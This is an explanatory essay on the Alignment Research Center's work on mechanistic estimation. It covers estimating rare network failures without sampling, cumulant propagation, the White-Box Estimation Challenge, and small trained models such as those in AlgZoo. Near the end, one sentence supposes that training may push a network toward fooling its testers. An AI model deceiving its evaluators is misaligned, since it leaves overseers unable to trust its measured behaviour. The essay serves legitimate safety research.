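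The contexts prevent the explanation from just containing the answer. In an earlier version of the principle, G had to estimate only the network's average output, so an explanation could have consisted of that number alone. In the final version, the input has two parts, a context c and a remainder x, and G has to estimate the average over x for a randomly chosen c. If c has 100 bits, there are about 10³⁰ of these averages, too many to list. Suppose the parity chain reads c and then ten more bits, each of which is 1 with probability 0.1. The average output is 0.446 if c contains an even number of ones and 0.554 if it contains an odd number. A short explanation can give the right average for every c only by describing how to work out the parity of c.

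The Center's interest in this comes from rare failures. Imagine a program that inspects a network's output and raises an alarm only if three conditions all hold. Each holds for one input in a million, and the weights show that the three are independent. The alarm then goes off with probability

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

Finding this out by running the network would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knows the structure can estimate how often each condition occurs separately, which takes only about three million runs. These estimates would be rough, because each condition would occur only about once in a million runs, but even 100 times as many runs would be a tiny fraction of 10¹⁸.

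The hardest part of justifying this estimate is showing that the three conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the alarm would go off once in a million inputs, a trillion times more often than estimated. An explanation has to use the weights to show that the conditions are independent, because a few million runs in which they never coincide can't show that.

The principle is a bold claim. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* that it would let someone estimate how often one chess program beats another by reasoning about the rules and each program's strengths and weaknesses, without having the programs play.

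### What counts as mechanistic

Nobody has a formal definition of "mechanistic". The working rule, as Winer states it, is never to assume that unseen behavior resembles the behavior already seen, in the whole network or any part of it. Suppose we have no explanation of a network with n input bits, and our best guess for its average output is 0. We then run it on 100 inputs and get 1 every time. A pollster would estimate the average at 1. The Center's rule gives an estimate of 100/2ⁿ, because we know that 100 of the outputs are 1 and have found no reason to change our guess of 0 for the rest.

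An example from number theory makes this seem less perverse. Give each whole number up to 2³⁰ a score of +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, then estimate the average score. Suppose the scores of 1,000 random numbers add up to 30. Sampling gives an estimate of 0.03. If we instead assume the scores behave like independent coin tosses, we expect the remaining scores to add up to zero, whatever the first 1,000 were, and the estimate is 30/2³⁰, or about 0.00000003. The second estimate is much closer to the truth. The Riemann hypothesis implies that totals like this one grow hardly faster than totals of coin tosses.

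The presumption of independence can also fail. For example, a circuit might output 1 when two conditions are met: x1 and x2 are both 1, and x2 and x3 are both 1. Treating the conditions as independent, each with probability 1/4, gives an average output of 1/16, but the correct average is 1/8 because x2 occurs in both. This error has an identifiable cause, and the Center's researchers expect the same to be true in general. According to their no-coincidence principle, whenever a system does something that would be extremely unlikely under a simple probability argument, some structure accounts for it. They use "explanation" to mean whatever points out that structure.

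Someone could object that the conjecture is impossible to refute because it contains an undefined term. In the talk *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025), Jacob Hilton of the Center admits that a formal definition would make the Center's work easier, but reports that its researchers can classify most cases confidently. For now, outsiders have to rely on the researchers' judgment. The first two conditions are exact, however, so anyone can check whether a particular method is as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation.

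### Where the estimator has to run the cases

Some facts about a network may have no reason behind them. Suppose a network reads 100 bits but only the first ten affect its output, and its outputs for the 1,024 settings of those ten bits look like coin tosses. By chance, 49% of them are 1. An explanation can include the fact that only ten bits matter, but the estimator still has to run the network on the 1,024 cases to find the 49%.

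The explanation reduces 2¹⁰⁰ cases to 1,024 but can't reduce them further, which is a small, local form of irreducibility. How much it helps depends on how many times the estimator can run the network. With 1,024 runs, the estimator gets the exact answer, while random sampling is typically off by about 1.6 percentage points. With 512 runs, it can check half the cases and count the rest as 50/50, which leaves a typical error of about 1.1 points, compared with 2.2 for sampling. The Alignment Research Center therefore asks only that its estimators match sampling in every case, and hopes that they will do much better on networks with a lot of structure.

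For a while its researchers suspected that some improvement on sampling was always possible. After N runs, sampling has a squared error proportional to 1/N. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the total of sampling's squared errors over every possible number of runs is infinite. The stronger conjecture was that a mechanistic estimator could always keep this total finite, which amounts to a logarithmic speed-up. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026), in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, announced on December 4 that this conjecture is false. They had found estimators that keep the total finite for several kinds of problem, such as estimating the share of possible true-or-false settings that satisfy a random logical formula. But an internal OpenAI model then found a counterexample to the general claim and proved that it works.

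So for some computations, no mechanistic estimator achieves even this modest gain. The result doesn't show that any trained network is among them. The original principle, which requires only equal performance, remains an open conjecture.

### Carrying averages through the layers

The best results so far are for networks with random weights, as they are before training. The task is to estimate the average of each output when the inputs are drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.

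The average output of a single neuron is easy to calculate without running it. Suppose the neuron outputs max(0, z), where z = 0.6·x1 + 0.8·x2 and the inputs are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Then z is also normally distributed with mean 0, and its variance is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. A standard formula gives the average output as 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Estimating this average to within 0.001 by sampling would take roughly 340,000 runs.

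The next layer is harder because the cut-off has changed the shape of the distribution, so its inputs no longer follow a bell curve. Cumulant propagation deals with this by keeping a summary of the numbers in each layer. Cumulants are a series of statistics. The first-order ones are the averages, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances, which measure how pairs of values vary together. Those of third and higher order are all zero for a bell curve, so they measure how far a distribution departs from one. The method works like this:

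1. Start with the cumulants of the inputs. Every variance is 1 and everything else is 0.
2. At each multiplication by weights, calculate the cumulants of the sums from the cumulants of their terms.
3. At each cut-off, replace max(0, z) with a polynomial that fits it well where z is likely to fall, and use the polynomial to estimate the new cumulants.
4. After the last layer, read off the averages.

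The procedure never runs an input through the network. It is a more elaborate version of the calculation with q for the parity chain, where a single probability summarized everything that mattered.

Tracking more cumulants improves the estimate but takes more computation. A layer of 256 neurons has 256 averages, about 33,000 different variances and covariances, and about 2.8 million third-order cumulants. The estimate is more accurate in wider networks because each neuron adds up many terms, and a sum of many weakly related terms comes close to a bell curve again. Wu and colleagues find that if they track cumulants up to order K in layers of n neurons, the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ. To get this result, they had to take special care with cumulants in which the same neuron occurs more than once. Without it, the error stopped shrinking as the network got wider.

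They prove that for a fixed number of layers and small enough errors, the best version takes on the order of n/ε² operations, a factor of n fewer than the n²/ε² for sampling. The proof covers neurons whose fixed function is a polynomial, which excludes max(0, z), but the experiments include it. At a width of 256, the best versions were around 1,000 times as efficient as sampling with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times with four. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the best cases with four layers take fewer than 1/100 as many operations as sampling, but that the method often takes longer to run because nobody has yet tuned it for hardware.

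Cumulant propagation has a larger advantage over sampling when events are rare. Wu and colleagues used it to estimate how often a chosen value in the network would exceed a high threshold, with about as much computation as running the network 5,695 times. Sampling with that many runs is worse than guessing zero for any event rarer than one in 5,695. Cumulant propagation had a relative error under 30% for events 100 times rarer than that, or about two in a million.

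### Deeper networks and a contest

Depth is the main weakness. With eight hidden layers at the same width, the versions that tracked fourth-order cumulants did worse than sampling. Each layer adds some error to what it receives from the layers before it. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error, relative to the variance of the outputs, is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ for L layers of width n, so a deeper network has to be wider to keep the same bound.

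In June, *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (Hilton, Christiano and Wu, 2026) invited outsiders to do better. The Center runs the contest with the company AIcrowd. Each program is given the weights of random networks and a fixed number of operations, and may use any method, including sampling. AIcrowd says that the organizers expect the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely, and that the leaderboard will test this expectation.

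The first phase used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, and allowed enough computation for about 65,000 runs. The best methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. One contestant describes such a method in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026). It runs every network on the same fixed set of evenly spread inputs. Its score, which combines error with the computation used, was 4.2 times better than that of plain random sampling. The method chooses its inputs well, but because that choice doesn't depend on the weights, it doesn't explain anything about a particular network.

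For the second phase, the organizers switched to networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep to make cumulant-based methods more competitive. This reduced the ratio of depth to width, L/n, from 1/8 to 1/64. Submissions closed on October 17, and the organizers had apparently not published a final ranking by early December. If a cumulant method wins, the change of network will have helped it. The first phase is fair evidence that, with current methods, running a deep random network is still the better way to learn its averages.

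### Trained networks with a few hundred weights

Random networks have little structure to explain, so success with them is only weak evidence about trained ones. Cumulant propagation relies on the values in each layer staying close to a bell curve. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and the method would leave them out unless there were a way to identify which ones to track.

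Hilton describes an earlier experiment on trained language models with up to four layers. The researchers picked words that a model would rank first for fewer than one in 100,000 random inputs, then used a limit of about 100,000 runs to try to estimate how often this would happen. A method that used the model's internal values did better than plain sampling. Two methods that searched for inputs likely to produce the word, then corrected for having searched, did better still.

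The Center has also gone back to much smaller trained networks. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* is a collection of models with between 8 and 1,408 weights, trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The smallest one it describes in detail has ten weights and reads two numbers, so it only has to find the smaller. Its researchers used what they learned from it to write a perfect version by hand. After reading x0 and x1, its two neurons hold

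max(0, x1 − x0) and max(0, x0 − x1)

and the network picks the first position if the first of these is larger. For the numbers 3 and 5, the neurons hold 2 and 0, so it correctly picks the 3.

The trained version does nearly the same thing, but some weights that should balance exactly are off by about one part in 2,000, so it makes mistakes when the two numbers are almost equal. The researchers used the size of the imbalance to calculate an error rate of about one in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. The calculation took a few operations, while sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs.

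They also used a method they call surprise accounting to check whether the explanation left anything to luck. The method assigns bits to every check on the weights that could easily have come out differently, and to any part of the accuracy that is still surprising given the explanation. An explanation is complete if the total is no more than the amount of selection that training applied to the weights. For the ten-weight model, the signs and rough sizes of the weights account for 14 bits, four comparisons for 4, and two near-equalities for about 22. The total is about 40 bits, which is plausibly the amount of selection that training had to supply.

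The researchers roughly matched sampling on a model with 32 weights that takes three numbers as input, and they believe they more or less understand it. The next model they studied closely has 432 weights and 16 neurons, takes ten numbers as input, and is right 95.3% of the time. They worked out what five of its neurons do. One holds approximately the largest number so far, excluding the latest, and others compare the latest number with the largest of various subsets. Most of the remaining 11 neurons have many strong connections, and the small errors in the descriptions add up, as they did for Gross and colleagues. Nobody at the Center could use this partial understanding to estimate the accuracy as well as sampling does, and they have posed the problem as an open challenge.

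Wolfram's puzzling network of about a hundred weights falls between the two. By this strict standard, his impression that even tiny trained networks are hard to explain seems right. But that doesn't mean they have no explanation. Researchers have already partly explained the 432-weight model, and they also wrote by hand a 22-neuron network that does the same task with 99% accuracy.

### Structure that nobody can find

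The 432-weight model is also recurrent, so it applies the same weights at each step. The Alignment Research Center expects such networks to be much harder than ordinary layered ones, even with random weights. Errors in separate random layers are mostly unrelated, but in a recurrent network the same accident can compound at every step. With enough neurons and steps, recurrent networks can also carry out any computation, and Wolfram's argument for irreducibility began from this universality. An estimator that worked for every program that stops within a million steps would work for every type of network, so a proof of the principle has to cover programs as difficult as any that Wolfram has in mind. Wu and colleagues list the average behavior of cellular automata among the problems on which people could test the principle.

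A deliberately scrambled network would be even harder to explain. Winer notes that most cryptographers believe any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no practical observer can learn more from its code than from running it. Examining the weights of a network scrambled this way would be no better than treating it as a black box. The matching sampling principle could still hold, because it only requires a short explanation to exist. The original program could serve as one, although nobody who had only the scrambled weights could find it.

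The Center's answer is a second version of the principle, in which a separate program follows the training run and records structure as it forms. This program can take at most a fixed multiple of the training time. If it took as long as training, the total computing time would double. The researchers' best guess is that the record will be a compressed description of the weights from which a program can quickly rebuild them. Winer admits that the researchers don't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example, and that continued failure to find one would be a serious warning sign.

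Even if this works, it won't help someone who downloads a finished model, such as Kimi K3, without a record of its training. The estimator may also have to accept the observer's notes without proof. Suppose the training program tried many random settings of the weights and kept one whose average output was high by chance. The observer can note this, but there may be no short way to prove it from the weights.

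People also want estimates for the inputs a network will receive in use, and no formula describes those inputs. Winer accepts that no one can deduce how often people ask for homework help, and would use samples to learn about the inputs but not about the network. This is because training has pushed the network toward looking good to its testers, and perhaps toward fooling them, while nothing has pushed the questions people ask in that direction.

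### Explanations that no person can read

The Center doesn't expect people to understand the explanations it seeks. An explanation could be as long as the network and just as incomprehensible, since it is meant for use by an algorithm. Hilton concedes that "explanation" may be a poor word for this. On de Regt and Dieks's view, such an explanation would give people no understanding, because nobody could use it to see consequences without calculating.

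The estimator and its explanation do better by Woodward's standard, and together they meet most of its requirements. The estimator has to give good answers for many different contexts, so it can show how the failure rate would change if part of the input were different. It also has to reach its answers through the structure that produces the behavior.

However, a person who consults them receives only numbers. Someone who learns that a model will fail once in a billion uses knows what a few billion runs would have shown, with much less computation, but doesn't know why the model fails. They are like a mathematician who knows from a computer check that a theorem is true but can't follow the proof. In one way they are worse off, because a proof checker verifies every line, while the estimator doesn't have to verify its explanation.

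How much this matters depends on the person's goal. An engineer who wants a safer model could adjust the weights to lower the estimated failure rate without knowing what the failure consists of. Wu and colleagues tried this kind of training on a very small scale, teaching a network with layers of 8 neurons to imitate a random one with layers of 16. It worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

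An investigator who wants to know what would trigger the failure needs something they can state, such as the three conditions in the alarm example. Hilton expects a good estimator to pick out combinations like that, such as three neurons that would cause harm if all active at once, even when nobody knows an input that activates them. A person could then read the part that matters and leave the rest to the algorithm. The matching sampling principle does not guarantee that such a part exists.
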